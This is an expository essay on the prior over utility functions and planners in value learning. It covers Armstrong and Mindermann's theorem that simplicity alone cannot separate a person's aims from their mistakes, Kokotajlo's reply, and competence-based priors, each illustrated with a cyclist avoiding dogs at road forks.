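# The prior over utility functions and optimisation algorithms in value learning

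## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Value learning is the attempt to have an artificial intelligence infer what people want so that it can act on it. The evidence is mostly their behaviour, including what they choose, avoid, buy and say. Researchers turned to the idea because goals are hard to write down by hand. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a very capable system with the task of curing cancer. The goal as stated does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The makers also have to build the system to pursue their intentions, because it could understand those intentions without acting on them. People, for example, know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

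The inference is hard because people also make mistakes. An AI that treats every action as evidence of what someone wants will conclude that people want to make those mistakes. To avoid this, it needs starting assumptions about what people might want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Those assumptions, expressed as probabilities, are a prior. Nobody has yet shown that any familiar kind of prior would lead to the right answer.

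### The cyclist and the dog

A woman cycling home comes to 20 forks in the road, each with one branch that leads home. She takes that branch at 17 forks and the other at three. An AI has watched the ride and will plan her routes from now on.

Suppose that nothing about the road, the weather or the hour sets the three exceptions apart. Most observers would say that she wants to get home and that her attention sometimes wanders. Now suppose there is a dog on the homeward branch at exactly those three forks and at none of the other 17. The exceptions now follow a rule, which could have several explanations. She may mistakenly think the dogs run loose, when they are all on chains. She may have a fear that she would rather be rid of, and would thank a companion who coaxed her past. Or she may simply want a ride without dogs and think it worth the extra distance.

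Each explanation fits the same 20 turns, but the route the AI should plan depends on which one is true. If she is mistaken about the chains, the AI should tell her so and send her straight home. If she wants to avoid dogs, it should send her round them. If she is afraid, the right route depends on how much a frightening minute matters to her compared with a longer ride, and on whether she wants help getting over the fear.

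### Utility functions, planners and priors

A *utility function*, written U, scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. One candidate for the cyclist gives a high score to every ride that ends at home and a low score to the rest. Another candidate also takes something off for each dog she passes. (Work in machine learning often uses a *reward function*, R, which is the same idea scored step by step.)

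A *policy* specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, represents a policy as a function that takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The cyclist's 20 turns are a small sample from her policy, which also covers how she would ride in snow, with the dogs moved to other roads, or after someone had told her about the chains.

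A *planner*, or optimisation algorithm, turns a utility function U into a policy, perhaps badly. A perfect planner finds the best route every time. A distractible planner misses some turns. A planner with a phobia steers away from dogs even when meeting them doesn't affect U.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities a learner gives its hypotheses before it sees evidence. One common way to choose them is by *description length*, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A sequence of ten thousand turns that alternate left and right has a tiny description length because a one-line loop can print it, while a list of ten thousand coin tosses usually needs a program about as long as the list. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(-K), so each extra bit halves the weight.

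The inference then follows Bayes' rule:

P(U, planner | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | U, planner) × P(U, planner)

The left side is the probability, after the AI has watched the person, that she has this utility function and this planner. On the right, the first factor is how probable her behaviour would be if she did, and the second is the prior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the AI calculates the product for every pair and then scales the results to add up to one. The hypothesis has to be a pair because behaviour depends on both an aim and a way of pursuing it, and the AI observes neither separately. Economists often fix the planner by assuming that people maximise expected utility. *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* rejects that assumption as psychologically unrealistic and asks for a model of behaviour in which people sometimes act against their own interests.

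All of this assumes that some pair of utility function and optimisation algorithm describes a real person at least roughly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats that as a substantive claim that is open to doubt. The paper argues that the field should move past what it calls the "preferentist" approach, whose theses include that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. If the claim is false, the formula still ranks the pairs, even though all of them are wrong.

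### Why an imitator can skip the problem

An AI that only has to behave like the cyclist doesn't need a utility function. It can learn her policy and copy it, including the detours. In the scattered case it will drift off course about as often as she does, and in the dog case it will turn away from dogs, without evaluating whether she should.

Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (republished on the AI Alignment Forum in 2018) explains why this falls short. Many of the most important uses of AI require better decisions than any available human expert makes. A more accurate model of the expert does not provide them, because even a perfect model would only reproduce the expert's decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, can do better than the demonstrator only through its model of the demonstrator's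 mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". That model determines which parts of the person's behaviour the AI should drop and, by implication, which parts it should keep.

*Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, a forum post, describes a learner with no error model. The learner starts with a mathematically ideal optimiser whose utility function, U, is unspecified, and looks for the simplest U that makes the optimiser behave as people do. The best fit will record people's confirmation bias, hindsight bias and poor use of evidence as things they want, and an AI that maximised this U would work to preserve those faults. The post then considers handicapping the optimiser with every bias known to psychology and fitting U again. This is an improvement, but any bias missing from the list ends up in the utility function, perhaps permanently. The same would happen with the cyclist's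 detours. If the learner's planner allows only for random slips, her regular avoidance of dogs can only be recorded in U, and the AI will conclude that she wants to avoid them whether or not she does.

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah uses the term *ambitious value learning* for the project of going beyond imitation by learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about. An AI would maximise this function, so that it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah offers this as a possible answer to the specification problem, which is the problem of defining, rather than computing, the behaviour people would want from an AI, so even a hopelessly impractical definition can count as an answer.

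### The easy goal inference problem

Since the aim is only to define what someone wants, one can remove the practical obstacles and see what difficulty remains. Christiano does this in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The AI gets unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a lookup table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. It must then find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He considered the problem wide open, and still very hard even for a person who makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

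These terms are generous, because in Shah's version the AI may place someone in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with false memories of her life so far, and record what she does. This removes three problems that would be serious in practice: the AI might act on its estimate of U before the estimate has settled, the estimate might fail in unfamiliar conditions, or the search might get stuck on a poor solution. For the cyclist, the table would include how she rides past dogs that are chained, loose or asleep, and how she rides after a course of therapy or an hour with the statistics on dog bites.

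One commenter on the post doubted that even this much data describes one person, because someone with different memories may have different values, and the table would then mix the wishes of many people. Shah replied that the AI could start with the person as she is now, keep her real memories, and add invented experiences only from that point on. But he accepted that if every change to her life history makes her a different person with different values, the search for her true utility function is doomed, as is any other scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility.

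Even without that doubt, the AI lacks a standard for telling a good answer from a bad one. Accuracy is the standard in most of machine learning, but it doesn't help here because the lookup table is already perfectly accurate and doesn't mark which entries are human mistakes. The error models in use when Christiano wrote were simple. They assumed either random noise in the observations of the expert or an expert who chose at random but favoured better options. He thought that people are not rational agents with some noise added, and that writing down all the ways in which they depart from rationality would probably be no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is "really" optimising doesn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people want an AI to pursue for them.

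There is disagreement about whether the problem has a solution. Christiano thought cognitive science might produce one, but was much more likely to show that the question was not well defined. A commenter on *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* called the problem "probably just ill-posed/incoherent" and advised against any approach that depends on solving it. The post tried to break the problem into more manageable parts, but it also identified few promising ways to attack it directly. The inference already works well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is nearly right. Christiano's doubts concern tasks like designing a city, running a company or setting policy.

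### Why more data does not wash out the prior

In ordinary prediction, the prior should hardly matter with this much evidence. If each observation is twice as probable under the true hypothesis as under its rival, ten observations multiply the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by 1,024, which is enough to outweigh a prior that favoured the rival by a thousand to one.

The argument needs the rivals to predict different things. In value learning many of them do not. A utility function and a planner affect the evidence only through the policy they jointly produce, planner(U). If two pairs produce the same policy, every possible observation is equally probable under both, the first factor in Bayes' rule cancels, and what remains is:

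P(U₁, planner₁ | behaviour) / P(U₂, planner₂ | behaviour) = P(U₁, planner₁) / P(U₂, planner₂)

When two pairs of utility function and planner predict the same behaviour in every situation, no amount of evidence changes the learner's initial odds between them. For the cyclist, suppose the first pair is a wish to get home and a planner that shies away from dogs, and the second is a wish to get home without meeting dogs and a planner that never errs. The strength of the shying can be set so that it produces a detour exactly where the dislike of dogs would make one worthwhile. Both pairs then fill in the whole lookup table identically, including the entries for chained dogs and for therapy. Asking her doesn't reveal which pair is correct, because her answers are entries in the same table, and the AI would need a further assumption about when people describe themselves correctly.

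Data determines the policy and so rules out every pair that would produce a different one, such as an efficient rider who is trying to reach the lake. It doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining pairs. This doesn't matter for forecasting the cyclist's next turn, since all the remaining pairs give the same forecast, but it matters for an AI that takes U out of the pair and plans with it. The learner also can't notice and correct a bad prior about aims as it could a bad prior about behaviour, because that error never makes its predictions fail.

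### The usual hope

The inference therefore depends on P(U, planner), the prior over pairs of utility function and optimisation algorithm. Researchers usually hope that a prior favouring simple, fast and approximately correct optimisers will put most of its weight on the pair a sensible person would pick.

Simplicity is meant to exclude explanations that are really lists, such as one that gives the cyclist 20 separate desires, one for each turn. Speed excludes planners whose programs are short but take absurdly long to run, such as one that simulates every possible future of the town before each fork. *cataloguing priors in theory and practice* describes preferences for simplicity and speed as already in use in machine learning, where a *speed prior* penalises a program for its running time. Approximate correctness excludes planners that pursue their goals badly or backwards. Without it,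 we could conclude that the cyclist wants to stay away from home and fails at 17 forks out of 20. A commenter on *reward learning summary*, another forum post, suggests expressing this requirement by giving each planner randomly chosen reward functions, measuring how much reward it typically earns, and assigning more prior weight to the planners that earn more. The commenter calls this an "evolutionary prior", reasoning that planners which usually do well are more likely to exist.

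Human values may be very complicated even if the rule for inferring them from a person is short, because the complexity is already in the person's brain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) drew this distinction in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*. He saw no strong reason to think that such a rule must be complex, at least for an AI with a limited task. But he also wrote that nobody had proposed satisfactory pseudocode (an outline of a program) for any variant of the problem, even in principle.

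Here, "magic" refers to the missing step of sorting behaviour into aims and mistakes, which people rely on a prior to do without saying why it should succeed. The scattered version of the ride needs little magic, because a wish to get home plus occasional inattention is short, quick to compute and competent, and its obvious rivals are not. In the dog version, the explanation that the woman shies away from dogs and the explanation that she would rather not meet them both pass all three tests. Theorists have proved that a preference for short explanations does not, on its own, separate aims from mistakes. Any difference in weight between the two explanations has to come from details of the prior that nobody chose with dogs or fear in mind, such as the programming language used to measure K.

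## Why the shortest explanation does not separate aims from mistakes

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and a simplicity prior is its mathematical form. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; published at NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann showed why a learner cannot count on this rule to infer what a person wants from what she does. They proved that certain useless explanations of a person's behaviour are always nearly as short as the shortest one. They also conjectured that the explanation a sensible observer would give is longer, and most of the later dispute is about this conjecture.

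### Every reward function fits

In their setup, a person moves through a set of states by choosing from a finite set of actions, and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of state and action. The policy π names a single action for every state, and all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias sits in the planner p. (A state can include everything that has happened so far, which allows the person a memory.) A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy if

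p(R) = π

As in the easy goal inference problem, the learner already knows the complete policy, and it knows the environment too.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Everything the cyclist does is therefore compatible with wanting to reach the lake, and also with wanting to meet as many dogs as possible. They connect this to David Hume's point that facts about what is don't imply anything about what ought to be without an added assumption.

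The ambiguity between planner and reward remains even after the learner has seen everything the agent does. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes is unchanged too. Watching an agent in one environment may not be enough to tell two reward functions apart, but watching it in more environments will help if the agent acts optimally.

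A policy's *regret* is how much less expected total reward it earns under R than the best possible policy would. The paper uses a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an AI adopts, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method does well on every problem without assumptions.

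The ride shows why the figure is a half. Suppose each detour rejoins the road before the next fork, so the cyclist meets all 20 forks whatever she does. Let R give +1 for each homeward branch and −1 for each other branch. The best ride scores 20 and the worst −20, so the largest possible regret is 40. A plan with n homeward branches scores 2n − 20, so its regret is 40 − 2n. Under the opposite reward function, −R, its regret is 2n. Her behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, and the two regrets add up to 40, so at least one of them is 20 or more, which is half the largest possible regret.

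This is unsurprising, because the learner has so far assumed nothing about planners. In other fields, a simplicity prior usually removes a no-free-lunch result. Such a prior would seem to penalise wishes to meet dogs and planners that ignore their input.

### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy. Two of them use a reward function, R_π, that gives 1 for the action the policy prescribes in a state and 0 for any other action.

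The *greedy pair* combines R_π with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this explanation, the cyclist wanted to turn toward home at 17 forks and away from it at three, and she made no mistakes. The planner is optimal for R_π even though it looks only one step ahead.

The *anti-greedy pair* reverses both parts, so the reward function is −R_π and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Under this explanation, she wanted the opposite of every turn she made and chose wrongly each time.

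The *indifferent pair* has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that returns π whatever the reward. Under this pair, the rider wanted nothing, and she would have ridden the same way whatever she wanted.

All three predict her behaviour without error in every situation. They differ in what an AI will do once it extracts the reward function and plans with it. The table gives the AI's regret on the 20 forks in the dog version of the ride, under two assumptions about what she wants. If she only wants to get home, each homeward branch counts +1 and each other branch −1. If she wants to get home without meeting dogs, the three detours also count +1, and riding past a dog counts −1.

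| Reward function the AI acts on | What it plans | Regret if she only wants to get home | Regret if she wants to avoid dogs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_π (greedy pair) | Her own ride, detours included | 6 | 0 |
| −R_π (anti-greedy pair) | The opposite branch at every fork | 34 | 40 |
| 0 (indifferent pair) | Any ride at all | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |

With R_π, the AI imitates her again. With −R_π, it takes her away from home at 17 forks and past all three dogs. With a zero reward, all rides are equally good, so its choice depends on its programmers' tie-breaking rule.

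None of the three pairs can be used to tell her mistaken turns from her correct ones, because she made no mistakes under the greedy and indifferent pairs, and every turn was an equally bad mistake under the anti-greedy pair.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

The proof that these pairs are short compares their description lengths with that of the policy.

Take any compatible pair (p, R) and the shortest program that writes it out. Add an instruction to apply p to R, and the result is a program that produces the policy. If that instruction takes a bits, then

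K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

So no compatible pair can be shorter than the policy by more than a bits, however clever it is.

Now start from the shortest program for the policy and build the degenerate pairs out of it. For the indifferent pair, one adds "return this policy, whatever the reward" and a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, one adds "give 1 if the action matches this policy, otherwise 0" and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs two minus signs more. If this wrapping never takes more than b bits, then

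K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest one and the one we want. The sum a + b depends on the programming language but not on the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if such operations never add more than c bits, and they argue that any ordinary language is c-reasonable for a small c.

The proof only limits how strongly a simplicity prior can favour the right pair over a degenerate one. If a + b came to 30 bits, the prior could still favour the right pair by about a billion to one. The proof does not limit how strongly the prior can favour the degenerate pair, and which of the two it favours is the subject of the conjecture.

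A fourth construction starts from the right pair instead of the policy. It reverses the reward function and replaces the planner with one that reverses any reward function it receives before planning. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the description is a few bits longer. This *negated pair* keeps all the detail of the original, including which errors are large and which are small, but its reward function is the exact opposite of the right one. An AI that acted on it would take the cyclist away from home at all 20 forks. A simplicity prior barely distinguishes the two pairs, which is one reason researchers also want the prior to favour competent planners.

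Changing the prior to exclude degenerate pairs is difficult. Armstrong later remarked that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others, almost as degenerate, would take their place. Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy pair, whose planner is trivial, and limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is trivial. Some people suggested requiring the two parts to be about equally complex. That excludes all three, but one can divide the forks into two groups by any simple rule and use the indifferent pair for one group and the greedy pair for the other, which splits the complexity in whatever proportion is required. Armstrong thought that anyone who kept adding information to exclude such pairs would end up writing out the right one by hand. According to an appendix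 to the paper, penalising running time doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either.

### The case that the intended pair is longer

The *intended pair* is the one that matches human judgement about what a person wants and where she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann could offer only qualitative reasons for thinking it longer than the degenerate pairs, because they had no formal definition of a reasonable pair. Having such a definition would probably have solved the problem already.

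A full description of human error contains a lot of detail. In one set of experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. The intended pair of utility function and optimisation algorithm has to include how strong this effect is for a particular person and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. One could also use the pair to calculate her regret in every situation she might face, which is a large body of numbers. People may feel that judging whether someone acted rationally is easy, but they feel the same about social skills, which are hard to program.

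Human judgements of rationality vary a lot even when the behaviour stays fixed. The paper uses this as evidence against the possibility that some short rule could derive a long explanation from the policy. American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. Experimental subjects disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions in a survey affects how people assess their own values. So the intended pair has to include information about whose judgement it matches, and perhaps when that judgement was made.

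The last reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for such a rule without success. The most explicit attempt, the economists' theory of revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally, so it treats a failure to reach an attainable goal as a sign that the person didn't want it.

These are reasons to expect a long explanation. They don't show how its length compares with that of the shortest program for the policy, and the conjecture depends on that comparison.

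### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, made this objection in 2019 and built an alternative on it. His Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is that the shortest program for a person's policy works by running the intended planner on the intended reward function. If it is true, the proof still holds, but the degenerate pairs are built from a program that already contains the intended pair. Each degenerate pair is then the intended pair plus extra code, so the intended pair is the shortest and a simplicity prior favours it.

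He answered the paper's reasons in turn. The intended pair may be enormously complex, but so is the policy, which comes from a large and messy brain in a varied world. The pair may contain information that the policy lacks, but so does every way of generating the policy, and the shortest way is by definition no longer than K(π). The search has been long, but physicists have also searched for centuries without finishing.

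Kokotajlo's most ambitious argument was a comparison with physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This equation has degenerate solutions as well. The universe might have begun as an empty void with a law that E happens, or the initial conditions might contain all of E already and the laws do nothing. By the same construction, both solutions are nearly as short as the shortest pair. Few philosophers of science would conclude that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics, so Kokotajlo thought the argument against Occam's razor proved too much.

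One answer is that a physicist who only wants predictions can use any pair that yields E, while a value learner has to take R out of the pair and act on it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar distinction. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we treat something as a rational agent in order to predict it. We attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, and the most compact description may not tell us that. Kokotajlo had anticipated this answer, pointing out that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, which requires the right division into laws and conditions. For example, if the only law is that E happens, then posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

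A commenter found a difference that I think survives this.

Laws of physics turn the state of the world at one moment into its state at the next, so a single history contains a vast number of examples of the same laws applied to different inputs. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and each person supplies only one example. If we could give a person different wants and watch how they acted with the same planner, we could immediately rule out a planner that ignores its input, but we can't.

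Armstrong defended the conjecture with a sharper argument about information. The intended pair can be used to calculate a *bias function*, which gives the size of the person's mistake in every situation. For the degenerate pairs, that function is a constant. So the intended pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces both the policy and a complicated bias function. He compared this to two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and the other unpacks into the same picture and another, largely unrelated picture, so the second file has to be larger. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because under his hypothesis the bias function adds almost no length to a program that already produces the policy. Armstrong agreed that a simple route from policy to bias function might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence against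 it.

The conjecture is therefore unproved, and Kokotajlo was right to say so. His own hypothesis is still a strong claim, because it requires the most compact account of a brain's behaviour to divide in two where human judgement would divide it. One critic said he would be astonished if people had any reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient. He expected better theories of the brain to have many components, and he expected people to argue, perhaps endlessly, about which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

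He also gave an everyday case in which the razor seems to work. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. Perhaps he does care, and each of these failings has its own excuse. Or perhaps he wants people to think he cares. The second explanation is much shorter, and many of us would believe it for that reason. The cyclist's detours are a harder case because a fear of dogs and a dislike of meeting them each explain all three detours with one rule.

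The negated pair is less of a problem if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. Suppose the two reversals make the negated pair five bits longer, so that the intended pair has 32 times its weight. An AI that maximises the probability-weighted average of the two reward functions will behave exactly as if it were sure of the intended one, because the average is 31/33 of R and ranks every ride as R does. But this requires the reversals to add length, and how much they add depends on the programming language.

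### The choice of programming language

An object's description length depends on the language used to describe it. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant is the same for all objects, but it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two languages.

In ordinary prediction, enough evidence makes up for a badly chosen description language. Evidence cannot do this when we choose between compatible pairs of utility function and optimisation algorithm, because they all predict the same behaviour.

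Two languages for describing the cyclist might differ in their built-in instructions. One has an instruction that makes a planner shy away from a thing, and the other has one that subtracts reward for meeting it. If each instruction saves ten bits and the explanations are otherwise equally long, a learner using the first language will conclude, at odds of 1,024 to 1, that she has a fear of dogs, while a learner using the second will conclude, at the same odds, that she doesn't want to meet them. Both learners have her complete policy, so neither will ever make a wrong prediction about what she does.

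Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the language. In a language that encodes the intended pair as the single symbol 0 and gives every other pair a very long code, the informal version of their theorem is false. The requirement that a language be c-reasonable is meant to exclude such cases, but it concerns only a few operations, and both of the cyclist's languages could meet it. Defining a reasonable language in general is an old and open problem.

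One could also choose the language on purpose. Armstrong observed that dividing behaviour into preferences and rationality is simple for anyone who has a human theory of mind, meaning the capacity to attribute beliefs and wants to others, and complex for anyone who lacks it. The intended pair might well be short in a language with that capacity built in. But somebody would first have to write the capacity as code, and it would be a normative assumption that doesn't come from the observed behaviour.

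### The box labelled "utility function"

Paul Christiano had encountered the same difficulty two years before the theorem. In the comments on Kaj_Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a post about whether AIs would form concepts similar to ours, he and Jacob Cannell argued about how hard value learning would be with unlimited data and computing power. Cannell thought that about 100 lines of mathematics might be enough. One would describe the class of all reinforcement learning agents (agents that learn to act to collect reward), leave the utility function unspecified, and search for the agent that best predicts a vast record of human behaviour. That agent's utility function could then be put into a more powerful agent.

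Christiano expected this to produce excellent predictions and a useless utility function. He thought that the most economical model of a person would directly describe the many particular effects that shape human thought, with no reward-maximiser in it. The search has to include a utility function, but that function need not represent the person's aims. It could use a full model of the person to predict her next action, and assign reward to that action. This is R_π again, and for anyone who makes mistakes it fits the data better than a model of a flawless agent with sensible aims, because that model fails to predict the mistakes.

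Cannell first replied that the data would settle nearly everything, since with an almost infinite and perfect record, the few bits of structure in the prior would hardly count. Christiano agreed and said this was his point, because if the structure hardly counts, nothing keeps the person's aims in the part of the model meant for them. Cannell then wrote his model in four lines, with a world model that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and rules for choosing the most valuable action. He saw that the reward function and the world model could substitute for each other. The reward could be 1 everywhere, with all the information about the person in the world model. He conceded that he needed more prior structure than the four lines contained.

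Cannell also proposed an experiment in which one AI would infer the scoring rule of an Atari game from expert play and train on it, while a second AI would copy the experts. Christiano accepted that the first could win. But he thought that most existing methods, given unlimited data and detailed enough states, would converge on whatever the expert most often does, which is copying. To play better, the learner would have to give the data little weight and rely on a simplicity prior for rewards, so that it could treat some of the expert's moves as errors. That may work for Atari, where the score is a simple feature of the screen, but the result would then depend on the prior, which Cannell had said the data would make unimportant.

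He next suggested that the learner could consider only models that would fit in a circuit the size of the human cortex, which neuroscientists know roughly. This rules out absurdly powerful planners and gives the model a natural reason for human mistakes, since a small circuit can compute only so much. Using this limit means accepting that the prior needs facts about people's brains as well as their behaviour. The limit also restricts only the size of the whole model, not how it is divided. A circuit that produces the cyclist's behaviour and then rewards her for it is hardly larger than one that only produces the behaviour.

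Cannell's third idea was to train the world model first, on how states follow one another, including periods in which the person does nothing. The learner would then fit the person's actions, with the world model as a starting point. This does keep the reward function out of the world model, which fitting everything together would not have done, but it does not help separate the reward function from the planner. Suppose the world model has learned that the dogs are chained and cannot reach the road, but the cyclist believes that they run loose. The world model does not include her false belief, so unless the programmers have provided for false beliefs somewhere else, the learner will attribute her detours to a wish to avoid dogs.

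Cannell still thought the approach could work, with increasingly detailed models of the brain as priors. He eventually wrote that, taken to its limit, it seemed to require reverse engineering the brain. Christiano mostly agreed with that description but doubted that the resulting systems would compete with AIs built by more direct methods.

### Wanting outcomes and wanting actions

The reward function R_π and the one that Christiano described both reward an action for being the one the agent takes, regardless of its consequences. If utility functions may do this, every behaviour is optimal for some utility function. That function assigns, after each history, utility 1 to the action the agent takes and 0 to every other action. Given a program for the agent's policy, it takes only a short set of instructions to specify this function.

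The 20 forks allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, different rides. If the reward can depend on the fork and the branch, each of those rides is the single best one under some reward function. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on two outcomes, progress towards home and dogs met, with a fixed value for each. The best choice is then the same at every fork without dogs, and the same at every fork with dogs. Only four rides can still be the single best: homeward at every fork, at no fork, only at forks without dogs, or only at forks with dogs.

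This helps with the scattered version of the ride, because no reward function of this kind makes her ride the single best one. A learner that looks for a definite aim therefore has to treat some of her turns as mistakes. In the dog version, however, her ride is one of the four, so the learner can still infer either that she dislikes meeting dogs and never errs, or that she wants to get home and shies away from dogs.

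The restriction also leaves two of the useless explanations in place. The indifferent pair satisfies it because a reward of zero depends on nothing, and the negated pair satisfies it because its reward depends on the same outcomes as the intended reward. The restriction excludes only the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, because both need R_π.

Rewards for actions come back if outcomes are described in enough detail. For example, rewarding the outcome "at home, having turned left at the sixth fork" rewards turning left. In Cannell's four lines, each state was a complete history of observations, which is how Christiano could encode her actions in a reward on states. A coarser list of outcomes prevents this, but people sometimes care about what they do as well as what results from it, as when they want to keep a promise or climb a mountain on foot. If the cyclist takes the hill road because she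 likes riding up it, a learner that counts only arrivals and dogs will treat the hill as a mistake and plan a flatter route.

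## Scoring a goal by how well the agent pursues it

A restriction to outcomes rules out neither the indifferent pair nor the negated pair, but the planner in each would be bad at pursuing almost anyone's goals. A prior that gives more weight to competent planners ought to exclude both. Researchers have tried to measure competence by testing a planner on many goals, and by testing how well an agent's behaviour achieves one goal it may have.

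### Testing planners on random goals

The "evolutionary prior" from the comments on *reward learning summary* favours planners with a high average reward, or score, on random reward functions. The commenter would draw simple functions more often than complex ones, and suggested a prior probability that grows exponentially with the score:

P(planner) ∝ e^(β × score)

The constant β sets how much competence counts. The commenter thought this would remove the no-free-lunch result.

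For simplicity, suppose that each random reward function picks one branch at every fork by coin toss, and gives +1 for that branch and −1 for the other. A perfect planner scores 20 every time. The indifferent planner produces the cyclist's actual ride whatever the reward function is, so it matches the coin toss at half the forks on average, for an average score of 0. A planner that reverses its reward function and then plans perfectly scores −20. With β = 1, the perfect planner gets e^20 (about 485 million) times the weight of the indifferent one, and the reversing planner's weight is negligible.

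The test does not rule out the greedy pair, because its planner always takes the most rewarding action and so earns the full 20 on these forks. The test uses random reward functions, so the planner's score is the same whether it is later paired with a sensible reward function or with R_π, which rewards doing whatever she did. Only the prior over reward functions can count against R_π.

The evolutionary prior also penalises every planner that makes mistakes. A planner that follows the reward at 17 forks and always turns away from the dogs at the other three averages 17, which gives it a twentieth of the perfect planner's weight at β = 1. So before the learner has any evidence about whether the cyclist would rather be rid of her fear, it favours the explanation that she dislikes meeting dogs and plans perfectly. The commenter also considered varying how the world responds to actions, but saw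 no harm, and perhaps some benefit, in favouring planners that suit the world we live in.

### The competence score

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed a score for a single agent and a single goal in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. It measures how unlikely the agent's success would be by chance:

g(U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent's policy does)

The score g is 1 if half of all random policies do as well as the agent, and 10 if one in 1,024 does. Kosoy's own version uses losses instead of utilities and was designed for agents that are themselves programs running in the world. The score always depends on a distribution of random policies and a prior over the worlds in which the policies would run.

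*Finding Goals in the World Model*, which three participants in a research training programme wrote in 2022, combines this score with a simplicity prior to infer what a person wants. (Finding the person within an AI's model of the world is a separate step.) Their rule is

P(U | policy) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U)

and the right side equals 2^(g(U) − K(U)). Each bit of competence doubles a goal's probability, and each bit of description halves it. The rule doesn't require people to have an explicit utility function in their heads. It only requires that they be fairly good at getting what they want.

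A goal U is credible when its competence score g exceeds K(U), by reasoning similar to a significance test in statistics. For any one goal, the chance that a random policy scores n or more is at most 2^(−n). A learner that tries every possible goal has many chances to see a high score by luck, but the weights 2^(−K(U)) add up to no more than one, provided that no program is the beginning of another. The chance that a random policy has any goal whose g exceeds its K by m bits or more is therefore at most 2^(−m). For a net score of 10, that is less than one in 1,000, however many goals the learner tries.

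### The cyclist's score

Suppose a random policy chooses a branch at each of the 20 forks by coin toss, so all 1,048,576 rides are equally likely. Suppose also that the goal "get home" takes 5 bits to describe, and that a ride scores higher on this goal the more homeward branches it includes.

The cyclist took 17 homeward branches. Of the 2^20 possible rides, 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 1,351 have at least 17, so the chance of doing at least as well is 1,351/2^20. This gives g = 9.6 and a net score of 4.6. A rider who tossed coins would have at most a 4% chance of reaching that net score for any goal.

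The main rival is the goal of taking exactly the branches she took. Only one ride satisfies it, so g = 20. Its description length depends on whether the exceptions follow a rule. If they are scattered, the learner has to list them, which takes 4.4 bits for how many there are (from 0 to 20) and 10.2 bits for which of the 1,140 possible sets of three forks they are. With the 5 bits for "get home", the total is about 19.5 bits. If there was a dog at each exception, a short clause about dogs covers all three. If that clause takes 4 bits, the total is 9 bits.

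| Goal | K(U) | g | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get home | 5 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Take exactly these branches, with scattered exceptions | 19.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Get home without meeting dogs | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| Stay away from home | 6 | 0.0 | −6 |
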